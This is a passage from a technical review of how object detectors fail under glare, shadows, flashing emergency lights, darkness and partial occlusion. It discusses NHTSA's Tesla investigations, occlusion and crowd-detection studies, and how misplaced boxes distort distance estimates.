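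Comparing detectors under the same condition is safer, but the results still don't show that any one family is better. Faster R-CNN didn't fail at any level of brightening, while Detectron2 failed at 0.165. But Detectron2 is a software library whose standard models include versions of Faster R-CNN, so training and settings probably explain much of the difference. Results also varied widely between images. For YOLOv5s under brightening, the standard deviation was 0.315, which was larger than the average.

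Pettersen and Zhu also retrained detectors on synthetic bad conditions. This could make the detectors more robust, but the gains shrank with further training, and too much training made them less robust again.

Their measure does not separate misses from false alarms, and glare can cause both. In AegisBench, simulated glare lowered Faster R-CNN's precision from 0.967 to 0.513, so nearly half of its accepted boxes did not mark a person.

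### Shadows and phantom braking

Shadows create strong edges that are not the boundaries of objects. Sunlit asphalt can be several times as bright as the shade beside it, so the shadow's edge may stand out more than the outline of a grey car on a grey road. A shadow across a car can divide it into two parts that don't look like the cars the detector was trained on. A shadow on an empty road can resemble the underside of a vehicle.

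If a driver-assistance system mistakes such a patch for an obstacle, it may brake unnecessarily, which drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes the agency's investigation of this problem in 695,000 Tesla cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA counted 25,900 reports after removing duplicates. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead. Many said it happened in sunshine on fast roads with shadows on them.

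The main danger is being hit from behind. If a car loses 15 mph evenly over two seconds and the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by about 4 metres before that driver brakes. This is uncomfortable, but a normal following distance leaves enough room. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case on June 29, 2026 without requiring action from Tesla. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

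The reports don't prove that shadows caused the braking. Sunny roads usually have shadows, and NHTSA gives no figure for how often the same cars passed shadows without slowing. A later module could also have misjudged an object that was detected correctly, such as a car in the next lane.

### Flashing emergency lights

Between 2018 and 2022, several Teslas using Autopilot, the company's earlier driver-assistance system, hit parked police cars, ambulances and fire engines.

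Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) counted 16 such crashes in *PaniCar* and asked whether the flashing lights could have affected detection. They filmed a white Honda Civic through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, with red and blue emergency lights off for 15 seconds and then on for 15. They ran four widely used detectors on every frame.

With the lights off, the detectors' scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD (another single-stage detector) repeatedly rose and fell, sometimes dropping below 0.4. RetinaNet's scores fluctuated too. In one pair of frames, SSD's score for the car was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. SSD's scores also fluctuated in footage from six other driver-assistance cameras and a phone.

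In footage from one dashboard camera, all four detectors' scores rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, the same frequency that a light sensor recorded from the lamp. That camera takes 24 frames per second, or about 18 per cycle, so a dip can last for several frames in a row. Three tracking programs run on top of Faster R-CNN did not make up for the lost detections.

The size of the effect depended on the lamp and the surrounding light. Faster R-CNN's confidence score for the car was still above 0.9 in about 90% of frames with a blue lamp, but a fifth of its scores were below 0.4 with a red and blue lamp. In a separate test with a phone camera five metres from a car, the detector's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would have detected the car throughout that test.

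Feldman and colleagues tried four existing programs for removing flare from images, but none raised Faster R-CNN's average score for emergency vehicles above the 0.63 it got on untreated video. They then retrained the detectors on night images with artificial emergency lights and added their own flare remover. Faster R-CNN's average rose to 0.81, with almost all of the gain coming from retraining. YOLOv3's average rose from 0.50 to 0.71, which required both steps. These scores do not show whether the changes also caused more false alarms.

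The experiments show a weakness in common detectors, but they do not show what caused the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector, and they cite driver distraction as a primary cause of the crashes. When they reported their findings, NHTSA replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to emergency lights. Tesla said that its bug bounty programme did not cover adversarial changes to the environment.

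### The investigation of Tesla's camera warnings

Glare is hard to prevent, so a driver-assistance system also needs to detect when its cameras' view is poor and warn the driver in time. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) does this. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded an earlier inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

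The alleged defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras cannot see well. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and so did not react to it.

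Nobody has published how far the 3.2 million vehicles drove in glare, fog or dust with FSD engaged, so a crash rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes. The count may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA also records Tesla's statement on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare. If this means that FSD reads the sensor's values before ordinary image processing, it could preserve detail that the processing would discard, but it could not recover differences between pixels that were already saturated.

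In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2, 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for test results on photon counting and for the times between a loss of visibility, its detection and the alert. It asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asked about changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility and any resulting increase in missed detections. A warning system faces the same trade-off as a detector, because drivers may learn to ignore alerts that come too often.

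The letter lists public claims for Tesla to justify, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla's answers were due by August 12, 2026. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. The investigation still appeared to be open on December 5, 2026, when an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首* (试驾备忘录, 2026), discussed it as a current case.

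### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, so sunlight does not blind it. Fog and dust also weaken radio waves far less than they weaken light. Radar measures distance and relative speed directly, but it shows an object's shape in much less detail than a camera does, and echoes from bridges and signs can look like obstacles.

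According to 试驾备忘录, Musk argues that conflicting sensors confuse the system and that this ambiguity is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla developed a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, but abandoned it on the grounds that it lowered the system's overall signal-to-noise ratio.

Adding radar to a camera can make a car safer or less safe, depending on how the software handles conflicting reports. Suppose that in glare the camera misses 30% of obstacles and the radar 10%, independently of each other, and that the camera reports a false obstacle in 1% of empty scenes and the radar in 2%. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 3% of obstacles but brakes falsely in about 3% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when both report one, false braking almost disappears, but the car misses 37% of obstacles, more than with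 the camera alone.

Some of Tesla's own history supports the other side. NHTSA found that some of the phantom-braking data coincided with the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which casts doubt on the claim that removing radar made the system's judgement clearer. Tesla also gave the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In the July letter, NHTSA called it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras and demanded the tests and messages behind it. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) repeats earlier reports that Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. In a private message, Musk reportedly conceded that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said that no satisfactory radar existed.

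The case for adding radar is stronger in glare, fog and dust than in ordinary daylight, because cameras make large errors in those conditions and radar's errors have different causes. But Feldman and colleagues note that the radar in the cars that hit emergency vehicles also failed to prevent the crashes, for reasons that remain unexplained. A combined system could give radar more weight when the cameras become unreliable, much as Mazhar and colleagues weighted their colour and thermal cameras. It would have to recognise when camera images are degraded, which NHTSA doubts FSD can do.

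## Partial occlusion: which hidden objects are missed and why

Darkness and glare affect all or much of the image, whereas partial occlusion by a parked car, a hedge or another person affects individual objects, even in perfect light.

Detectors miss partly hidden objects for three main reasons. The hidden parts may be the ones the classifier relies on most. The occluder's appearance may lower the object's score. And in a crowd, non-maximum suppression (NMS) may delete a correct box because it overlaps a neighbour's box too much.

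### Hidden parts and misleading pixels

Suppose a simple classifier adds up the evidence that a region contains a person. It starts at −2.0, because most regions contain nobody, and adds 2.0 for legs, 1.5 for a torso and 0.5 for a head. The score is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t is the total. A fully visible person has a total of 2.0 and a score of 0.88. Hiding the head lowers the score only to 0.82, but hiding the legs lowers it to 0.50. If a car hides the legs, the region also contains a bonnet and a wheel, which are evidence against a person. If they subtract another 1.0, the score falls to 0.27, and a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.3 discards the box.

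These weights are invented, and real networks combine features in more complicated ways. But in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) found that detectors missed real pedestrians with hidden legs far more often than those with hidden heads. They ran eight detectors on street images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. Annotators had marked 17 points on each body, such as ankles, elbows and eyes, and noted whether each was visible.

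At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of the pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden than when it was visible. The gap was 12.2 points for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 points for eyes, ears and noses. A typical difficult case is a pedestrian behind a parked car, with only the head and upper body in view.

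The gaps don't measure how much each body part matters on its own. Someone with a hidden ankle often has a hidden knee too, so less of the body is in view. The detectors may also have drawn boxes around only the visible part of some people, too small to count as correct. The head figure includes people walking away from the camera, whose eyes count as hidden by their own bodies even though nothing stands in front of them. The detectors found people seen from behind more reliably than people facing the camera, so the figure probably understates the effect of an obstacle covering the face.

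The size of the effect also depends on the detector. A hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 6.4 percentage points for Cascade R-CNN, a pedestrian detector, and by 32.7 points for YOLOv12-S, a general one. Further training on pedestrian images reduced the increase for YOLOv12-S to 20.9 points, although its overall miss rate at this threshold rose from 19.8% to 22.9%.

In *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* (2020), Wang, Sun and colleagues tested how covering an object's surroundings affects detection. They pasted people, animals and plants onto pictures of six kinds of vehicle, and separately varied how much of the vehicle and the background they covered. A detection counted only if the highest-scoring box had the right class and an IoU above 0.5. Faster R-CNN scored 98.0% on the unaltered pictures. The table gives its scores on the altered ones.

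| Share of vehicle hidden | 0–20% of surroundings covered | 20–40% covered | 40–60% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 88.8 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| 40–60% | 72.9 | 66.0 | 60.7 |
| 60–80% | 46.3 | 36.1 | 27.0 |

Within each row, the hidden share of the vehicle stays in the same range, but the score falls as the occluders cover more of the background, by 19 points for heavily hidden vehicles. Wang and colleagues conclude that the occluders cause errors in the region proposal network. Some of the drop may instead come from hiding helpful background, such as the road under a car.

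### Suppression in crowds

NMS can delete a partly hidden person's box after the detector has recognised the person correctly. Suppose two people stand one behind the other. Each has a box 60 pixels wide and 180 pixels high, and the rear person's box is 15 pixels further to the right. The boxes are offset by a quarter of their width, so their IoU is (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25), or 0.6. The detector gives the front person a score of 0.9 and the rear person 0.6, and both pass a confidence threshold of 0.3.

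Suppose one pedestrian stands partly behind another and their boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.6. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) with an overlap limit of 0.5 keeps the higher-scoring box and deletes the rear person's. Lowering the confidence threshold would not restore the deleted box, because it had already passed that threshold. Raising the overlap limit to 0.7 would keep the box, but two boxes on the same person with an IoU of 0.6 would also survive, so a lone pedestrian would be counted twice.

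With an IoU limit of 0.5, NMS deletes the lower-scoring of two equal-sized, side-by-side boxes when the other covers more than two thirds of it. If the front box covers only half of the rear one, the IoU is 0.33 and NMS keeps both. NMS therefore causes misses mainly in tightly packed groups. People don't fill their boxes, though, so a good part of the rear person may still be visible when NMS deletes the box.

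### Scenery and other people as occluders

A van in front of a pedestrian hides body parts and adds misleading features. Another pedestrian in front also hides body parts, but adds features that support the class "person" and creates a risk that non-maximum suppression will discard the hidden pedestrian's box as a duplicate. A better suppression rule would therefore not help detect a pedestrian behind a van.

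In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) sorted partly hidden pedestrians by what hid them. They used pixel-by-pixel labels for the validation images of CityPersons, a standard collection of street scenes, to find people whose own pixels filled less than 60% of their bounding box, then checked what filled the rest. Of 2,549 pedestrians, scenery partly hid 364, other people partly hid 438, and both partly hid 130.

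Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors but give miss rates only for clearly visible pedestrians, so their results don't show whether occlusion by scenery or by crowds causes more misses. They argue that the two should not count equally for safety, because missing someone directly in front of a car matters more than missing someone in a distant crowd. The usual benchmark leaves out anyone less than 65% visible, which can exclude a pedestrian right in front of the vehicle.

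### How detection declines as more is hidden

Feifel and colleagues also collected published results for CityPersons, grouped by visibility. The metric is the log-average miss rate, the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine thresholds chosen to allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. The table gives the range for the seven detectors with results in all three groups.

| Visible share of the pedestrian | Log-average miss rate |
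|---|---|
| 90% or more | 5.8–7.3% |
| 65–90% | 8.0–13.4% |
| Less than 65% | 43.9–53.3% |

The best result in their collection for the least visible group was 32.6%, from a detector called F2DNet.

Faster R-CNN's scores on the pasted-over vehicles also fall faster as more is hidden. With little of the surroundings covered, the score drops by 9 points, then another 16, then another 27. The simple classifier above suggests that this happens because a fully visible object provides more evidence than the classifier needs, so losing a little barely changes the score. Once the surplus is gone, each further loss lowers the score more.

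An experiment on a related task, estimating which way objects face, gave a similar curve. In *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos*, Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2026) placed a black rectangle over a growing share of each object's box. Their model received each object's location and had to estimate its orientation to within 30 degrees. It was correct for 79.8% of objects with nothing covered, 74.8% at 40% covered, 70.8% at 50%, 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%. A detector might still find a car whose direction is no longer clear, so the curve is only a rough guide to how much occlusion leaves too little visual evidence for detection.

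How much of the object is hidden does not determine the drop in accuracy on its own, either. In a separate test with more realistic occluders hiding 60 to 80% of the object, the same model was correct 63.0% of the time, compared with 44.0% when a rectangle covered 70% of the box. This may be because a single block hides whole parts, while irregular occluders leave pieces of many parts visible.

### High confidence when the wanted object is hidden

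A falling score gives other software a hint that something is wrong, but the score may not fall if a similar object is nearby. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, July 2026) tested this with open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever object a user names. A robot might use such a detector to decide whether it can see the soup can it has to pick up or should move its camera first.

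He placed 3 to 12 other food items between a simulated camera and the target, with 75 scenes for each number of items. The target counted as visible if at least 40 of its pixels appeared in the image. The table gives the results for Grounding DINO, a widely used open-vocabulary detector.

| Items in front of the target | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the target visible | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
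| Mean confidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Scenes in which the detector reported the target | 95% | 97% | 95% | 92% |

The detector's confidence stayed the same because it drew boxes around other items of the same category. When 12 items were in front of the target, none of the detector's confident boxes was on it. A robot that moves its camera only when confidence is low would therefore not move in most of the scenes where it needed to. In every scene, at least one of 24 other camera positions would have brought the target into view.

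Even when the target was in plain sight, only 29% of Grounding DINO's confident boxes were on it, because the boxes often enclosed the whole cluster. For OWLv2 and SAM 3, the figure was 100%, and their scores did fall as the target disappeared. But they too had no confident boxes on the target when it was behind 12 items. At a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the views with a visible target, OWLv2 also reported the target in 95% of the most crowded scenes.

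Confidence can also fall when nothing blocks the view. When the items formed a ring around the target, it remained visible to the camera in almost every scene, but Grounding DINO's detection rate fell from 100% to about 40%.

He found the same problem in real video. In 138 frames where the visible area of the tracked object had shrunk to less than 30% of its usual size, Grounding DINO reported an object of the right category in 99%, but 94% of those boxes missed the tracked object. Confusion with a similar object explains only some of these errors, because even in clips with no second object of the same category, the box landed on the tracked object in only 8% of the frames. Some of the boxes counted as misses may have been on the right object but too large, since He compared them only with the visible part.

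The study tested three open-vocabulary models, mostly in scenes full of similar objects, so its numbers will not apply to every detector. But the same mistake is possible with an ordinary pedestrian detector, because a score of 0.95 for the person in front does not indicate whether someone is standing behind them.

### Part-based models

One remedy is to judge an object by the parts that remain visible. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) developed CompositionalNet, a model that does this. It learns how the parts of each class are arranged from different viewpoints. At each position in the feature map, it compares how well the features fit the expected part of the object and how well they fit something in front of it. If an occluder fits better, that position counts much less against the object. In the earlier example, the car's bonnet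 would then subtract less than 1.0 from the pedestrian's total.

Wang and colleagues added a way to find the object's bounding box, in which each visible part votes for the object's centre and two opposite corners of the box. For example, a rear wheel indicates roughly where a car's roof and front bumper are, even if a hedge hides them.

When 60 to 80% of the vehicle was hidden but little of its surroundings was covered, the part-based detector scored 71.5% and Faster R-CNN scored 46.3%. When 40 to 60% of the surroundings was covered as well, the scores were 68.2% for the part-based detector and 27.0% for Faster R-CNN. On the most heavily hidden vehicles in real COCO photographs, the part-based detector scored 59.6% and Faster R-CNN scored 24.6%. Much of the gain came from the corner votes. In the hardest simulated setting, one version of the part-based detector scored 66.8% with voting and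 46.5% with an ordinary region-proposal network instead.

The method did slightly worse on fully visible vehicles in the simulated test, 92.6% against 98.0%. It also took 0.3 seconds per image, which is too slow for most live video. The tests covered only six kinds of vehicle at one size and scored only the best box in each image, so they don't show how well the method would separate people in a crowd.

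### Training with hidden objects

A simpler remedy is to hide parts of the objects during training, which requires no change to the detector and does not slow it down in use. CutOut, a common technique, blanks out random patches of the training images. With CutOut, Faster R-CNN's score on vehicles that were 60 to 80% hidden rose from 46.3% to 54.2%, while its score on fully visible vehicles fell only from 98.0% to 97.4%.

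Training with realistic occluders worked better than training with the blank patches used in CutOut. On the hardest group of real photographs, Faster R-CNN scored 24.6% with ordinary training, 33.3% with CutOut and 45.6% after training on images with pasted people, animals and plants. This is probably because the detector can learn from blank patches to recognize objects with parts missing, but not to handle the misleading features of a real object in front.

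The best of these scores was still 14 points below the part-based detector's, which was trained only on fully visible vehicles. Kortylewski and colleagues argue that occluders vary too much in shape, appearance and position for any training set to cover every combination.

### Detectors for crowds

Researchers working on crowded scenes have recently tried to make the scores that NMS uses more reliable. If only a person's head is visible, the classifier may give the box a high score for "person" even though the detector's estimate of where the feet are is very uncertain. Ordinary NMS ranks boxes by class score alone, so it doesn't account for this uncertainty.

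Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DensePed-Lite*, address this by lowering the score of uncertain boxes. Their detector, published in September 2026, is based on the small YOLOv11n model. It predicts a range of possible positions for each edge of a box and computes the final score as

σ(S + f − λV),

where S is the class score before conversion to the 0-to-1 scale, f is a learned term for how sharply the predicted positions peak, V is their variance, λ is a learned weight and σ is the formula that turned the total into a score in the earlier example. Two further changes help the network combine features from around and behind gaps in what it sees.

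On CrowdHuman, which has about 23 people per image, recall rose from 67.8% to 71.3%, or nearly one more person found per image, and precision rose from 83.8% to 85.8%. On CityPersons, recall rose from 51.3% to 52.9% and precision from 76.0% to 79.7%. Used alone, the new scoring produces about two thirds of the mAP50 gain on CityPersons. The detector also needs slightly less computation than YOLOv11n.

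The results are not broken down by visibility, so it is unclear how many of the additional people were partly hidden. The scoring formula changes only the order in which NMS considers boxes, not the overlap rule, so the rear person's box in the worked example, at an IoU of 0.6, would still be removed.

Removing NMS does not solve the problem either. In the same comparison, RT-DETR, which doesn't use NMS, found 70.4% of the people in CrowdHuman, while YOLOv11s, a larger version of YOLOv11n that does use it, found 71.9%. This suggests that the detectors never produced a good enough box for many of the people they missed in crowds.

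### A partly hidden stop sign in a storm

Occlusion and bad weather often occur together. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) combines them in a driving simulator. A car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph while five detectors (two YOLO models and three transformers) score the sign. The detectors pass if their average score reaches 0.75 before the car is within 25.55 metres of the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and stays at or above 0.75 afterwards.

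The average was about 0.70 at the stopping distance in one dusk scene with heavy cloud, the heaviest simulated rain, fog and a tree partly covering the sign. It passed 0.75 at 19.55 metres, then fell back and fluctuated, and stayed high only in about the last 8 metres.

Vassilev and colleagues also saw unstable scores on a real road, with a person standing partly in front of a stop sign. At 10 mph, the average score passed 0.75 about 28 metres from the sign, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres before recovering. At 25 mph, all five detectors still gave the sign scores near zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres, so comparing the detectors would have given no warning.

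Vassilev and colleagues give no results for the tree scene with only the tree or only the storm, so it is not possible to tell whether the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. For example, if the tree alone delayed acceptance of the sign by 5 metres and the storm alone by 4, a joint delay of more than 9 metres would mean that each made the other's effect worse.

The closest comparison uses a parked ambulance that partly hides the sign. In clear weather with no obstruction, the detectors accepted the sign well before the stopping distance. With the ambulance in clear weather, they accepted it only within 13.55 metres, at least 12 metres later. Heavy daytime rain reduced the distance further, to 11 or 12 metres. A night scene with cloud, rain and fog gave about the same result.

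In this example, the ambulance caused most of the loss in performance, and the weather added about 2 metres. But the ambulance may have blocked the view so completely at longer range that the weather could make little further difference, and this example also lacks a result for rain without the ambulance.

Rain makes a late detection more dangerous because the car needs more room to stop. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a driver with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. But they judged the rainy scenes by the dry-road distance, so the detectors were even further from a safe result in those scenes than the test suggests.

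## When the box is misplaced rather than missing

A distance estimator returns nothing for a pedestrian if it receives no box, but if the box is too short, it returns a wrong distance that looks normal. The effect of darkness and occlusion on later modules therefore depends on how often the detector omits a box and how often it only misplaces one.

Box error is hard to measure fairly, because only detected objects have boxes, and detectors miss the hardest objects first. Suppose a detector finds 100 pedestrians in good light. Its boxes are off by 2% of the person's height for 60 easy pedestrians and by 12% for 40 hard ones, so the average error is 6%. At dusk, every error grows by half, but the detector also misses 35 of the hard pedestrians. The average error over the remaining 65 falls to 4.2%, even though each of their boxes is less accurate than it was in good light.

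The same caution applies to the steady boxes in AegisBench, where YOLOv11's average IoU with its own clear-image boxes on SARD stayed between 0.78 and 0.98. Motion blur was an exception. On HERIDAL, Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that the mildest blur lowered YOLOv11's average IoU to 0.62 for the 34 people it still detected.

The usual matching rule also misclassifies the largest box errors. If a box has the right width but leaves out a fraction q of the person's height, its IoU is 1 − q. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, a box that leaves out more than half the person's height therefore counts as a miss instead of a box error.

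### Box accuracy in low light

Comparing average precision at a loose and a strict overlap threshold gives a rough idea of how much darkness moves boxes. If darkness only deleted boxes at random, both scores should fall by about the same proportion, but if it also moved the remaining boxes, the strict score should fall by a larger proportion.

Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, measured both for a detector trained on raw sensor data. They took scenes containing 500 brightly lit people and simulated the scenes again with fewer photons. One version kept the camera's gain fixed, so the image darkened, and the other raised the gain to restore the brightness. The table gives average precision at IoU thresholds of 0.5 (AP50) and 0.75 (AP75).

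| Mean electrons per pixel in the person's box | Fixed gain, AP50 | Fixed gain, AP75 | Raised gain, AP50 | Raised gain, AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,969 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 101 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 33 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 11 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

The column headings for these scores are in reverse order in the published tables. This must be a mistake, because accuracy cannot rise as the overlap test gets stricter.

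With fixed gain, the drop to 11 electrons reduced AP50 by 76% and AP75 by 83%. Most of the loss appears even in AP50, the looser test, which suggests that missing boxes matter more than shifted ones. With raised gain, the losses were 19% and 30%. The detector missed far fewer people, and misplaced boxes made up a larger share of the remaining loss. Higher gain adds no light, so its large benefit suggests that the detector failed partly because the images looked too dark.

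Size affected box accuracy more than light did. In real images, AP50 was 0.39 and AP75 was only 0.02 for the smallest people, whose boxes were under about 14,500 pixels in area. For the largest people, AP50 was 0.82 and AP75 was 0.64.

Annotators may also draw less accurate boxes on dark images. At an IoU threshold of 0.8, the detector scored 0.15 on real dark images and 0.18 on matched synthetic ones, which keep the boxes that annotators drew in good light. Pais and colleagues suggest label quality as one possible reason for the gap. *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) found that scores for detecting faces in the dark dropped substantially at a threshold of 0.7, regardless of the method used to brighten the images. But scores also fall under a stricter threshold in daylight, so this drop alone does not show that darkness made the predicted boxes less accurate.

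### What counts as the right box for a hidden person

When a parked car hides someone's legs, the lower edge of the body isn't visible in the image. A detector can only estimate it from the visible parts, for example by having each part vote for the corners of the box, as CompositionalNet does. Datasets differ on whether the box should include the hidden parts of the body.

| What the box covers | Datasets |
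|---|---|
| The whole person, including hidden parts | KITTI, EuroCity Persons, nuImages |
| Only the visible part | COCO, Waymo |
| Both, as separate boxes | Caltech, CityPersons, CrowdHuman |

In *CrowdHuman*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2018) compared most of these conventions. They consider whole-body boxes harder to predict because the detector has to place hidden edges, and because annotators disagree on where those edges belong. They add that in crowds, a detector may shift one person's box onto a neighbour.

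Annotation rules can also introduce errors. In *CityPersons* (2017), annotators draw a line from the top of the head to the point between the feet, and software makes a box 0.41 times as wide as the line is long. If an annotator places hidden feet too high and the line is 10% too short, the box is also 10% too narrow, and its IoU with the correct box is 0.81.

A detector trained to box only the visible part of a pedestrian can fail on a dataset that labels the whole body, and vice versa, even if it does exactly what it was trained to do. Suppose a wall hides the lower 60% of a pedestrian who would be 180 pixels tall. The visible-part box is 72 pixels high and the whole-body box is 180, so if they are equally wide, their IoU is 0.4. This is below the commonly used threshold of 0.5, so a box that is correct in one dataset counts as a miss in the other.

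Liao, Acuna and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets*, measured how much mixing annotation conventions lowers detection accuracy. They trained a model to redraw one dataset's boxes in the style of another before combining the two for training. On average, this raised mAP by 1.88 points and AP75 by 2.65. Some of the gain came from reconciling class definitions, such as whether a cyclist's box includes the bicycle.

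### How often occlusion shortens boxes

In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) checked predicted box heights on KITTI, a collection of street images recorded from a car in Germany. KITTI's annotators labelled each pedestrian as fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded or unknown. The researchers trained the detector YOLOv8x three times from different random starting points and tested it on images containing 709 pedestrians.

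The median predicted height was 0.99 to 1.00 of the annotated height at every occlusion level. But 15% of the boxes for largely occluded pedestrians were more than 10% shorter than annotated, compared with 1% for fully visible ones. The detector missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians, 10% of partly occluded ones and 3% of fully visible ones.

Out of every 100 largely occluded pedestrians, about 27 had no matching box, though some of these may have had a box that was too badly placed to match. About 11 had a box more than 10% too short, and the other 62 had a box that was close to the right height or too tall.

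Most of the short boxes had low confidence, so the confidence threshold partly determines which error a later module receives. A higher threshold removes many of the short boxes, but the detector then misses the people in them.

These results may not hold elsewhere, because the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of street image, with whole-body boxes in both. On 350 street images from Lagos, the KITTI-trained detector's mAP50 was 0.45, down from 0.88 on KITTI. A detector trained on CityPersons scored 0.74 on the Lagos images. The two training sets differ in size, location and camera as well as annotation rules, so the gap between the detectors cannot be attributed to annotation rules alone.

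The team had first tried to improve the detector itself. Hiding parts of the training images raised mAP50 on KITTI's hardest pedestrians by 0.041 but did not help on CityPersons. Adding a depth map to the detector's input lowered accuracy in every version they tried.

### From box height to distance

Software can estimate a pedestrian's distance from a single camera image because people look smaller the farther away they are:

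distance = focal length × real height / box height,

with the focal length and box height in pixels. Onyenweaku and colleagues use a real height of 1.83 metres, the median that the annotated boxes of visible KITTI pedestrians imply. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a box 64 pixels high means a distance of 20.0 metres. If the box is 10% short, the estimate becomes 22.2 metres.

More generally, a box that is too short by a fraction q multiplies the estimated distance by 1/(1 − q). A box 20% too short adds 25% to the distance, and a box half the right height doubles it. The error always makes the pedestrian seem farther away, which is dangerous because the car may brake too late.

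For most detected pedestrians, differences in body height affect the distance estimate more than occlusion does. The median real height implied by the detector's boxes was 1.825 metres for visible pedestrians and 1.813 metres for largely occluded ones, a difference that shifts the estimate by less than 15 centimetres at 20 metres. Height ordinarily varies between people by about 6%, which changes the estimate by 1.3 metres at the same distance. A child 1.2 metres tall standing 20 metres away has a box 42 pixels high, from which the formula estimates a distance of 30.5 metres.

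When the box is small, the distance estimate is very sensitive to single-pixel errors. A box one pixel too short adds about 0.3 metres to the estimate at 20 metres and 1.3 metres at 40. If the box's height flickers by one pixel between frames at 30 frames per second, a pedestrian standing 20 metres away appears to move at about 10 metres per second, so the software has to smooth the estimate over time.

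Even careful annotation leaves errors of this size. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) asked annotators to place each edge to within two pixels. If the top and bottom edges are both two pixels too far in, a box 64 pixels high shrinks to 60, and the estimated distance rises from 20.0 to 21.4 metres.

Feifel and colleagues argue that false alarms close to real pedestrians disrupt a vehicle less than false alarms where there is nobody. That is reasonable if the vehicle only has to detect whether someone is there, but estimating distance also requires a box that fits the pedestrian.

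### Why depth maps err towards the occluder

A depth map gives the distance to the first surface visible at each pixel. If a car hides a pedestrian's legs, the depths in the lower part of the pedestrian's box are distances to the car. An estimate based on those pixels makes the pedestrian seem too close, whereas a short box makes the pedestrian seem too far away.

When an occluder makes an object seem too close, the size of the error depends on how the software combines the depths of the pixels in the box. Suppose an occluder 14 metres away fills 40% of the box and a person 20 metres away fills the rest. The software would place the person at 14 metres if it used the smallest depth, 17.6 metres if it used the mean, and the correct 20 metres if it used the median. *A Real-Time Diminished Reality Approach to Privacy in MR Collaboration* (2025) describes this problem in a mixed-reality system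 that averages the depths inside each YOLO box. A table in front of an oven shifted the average, and the system put the oven's three-dimensional box in the wrong place.

### Using the disagreement to detect occlusion

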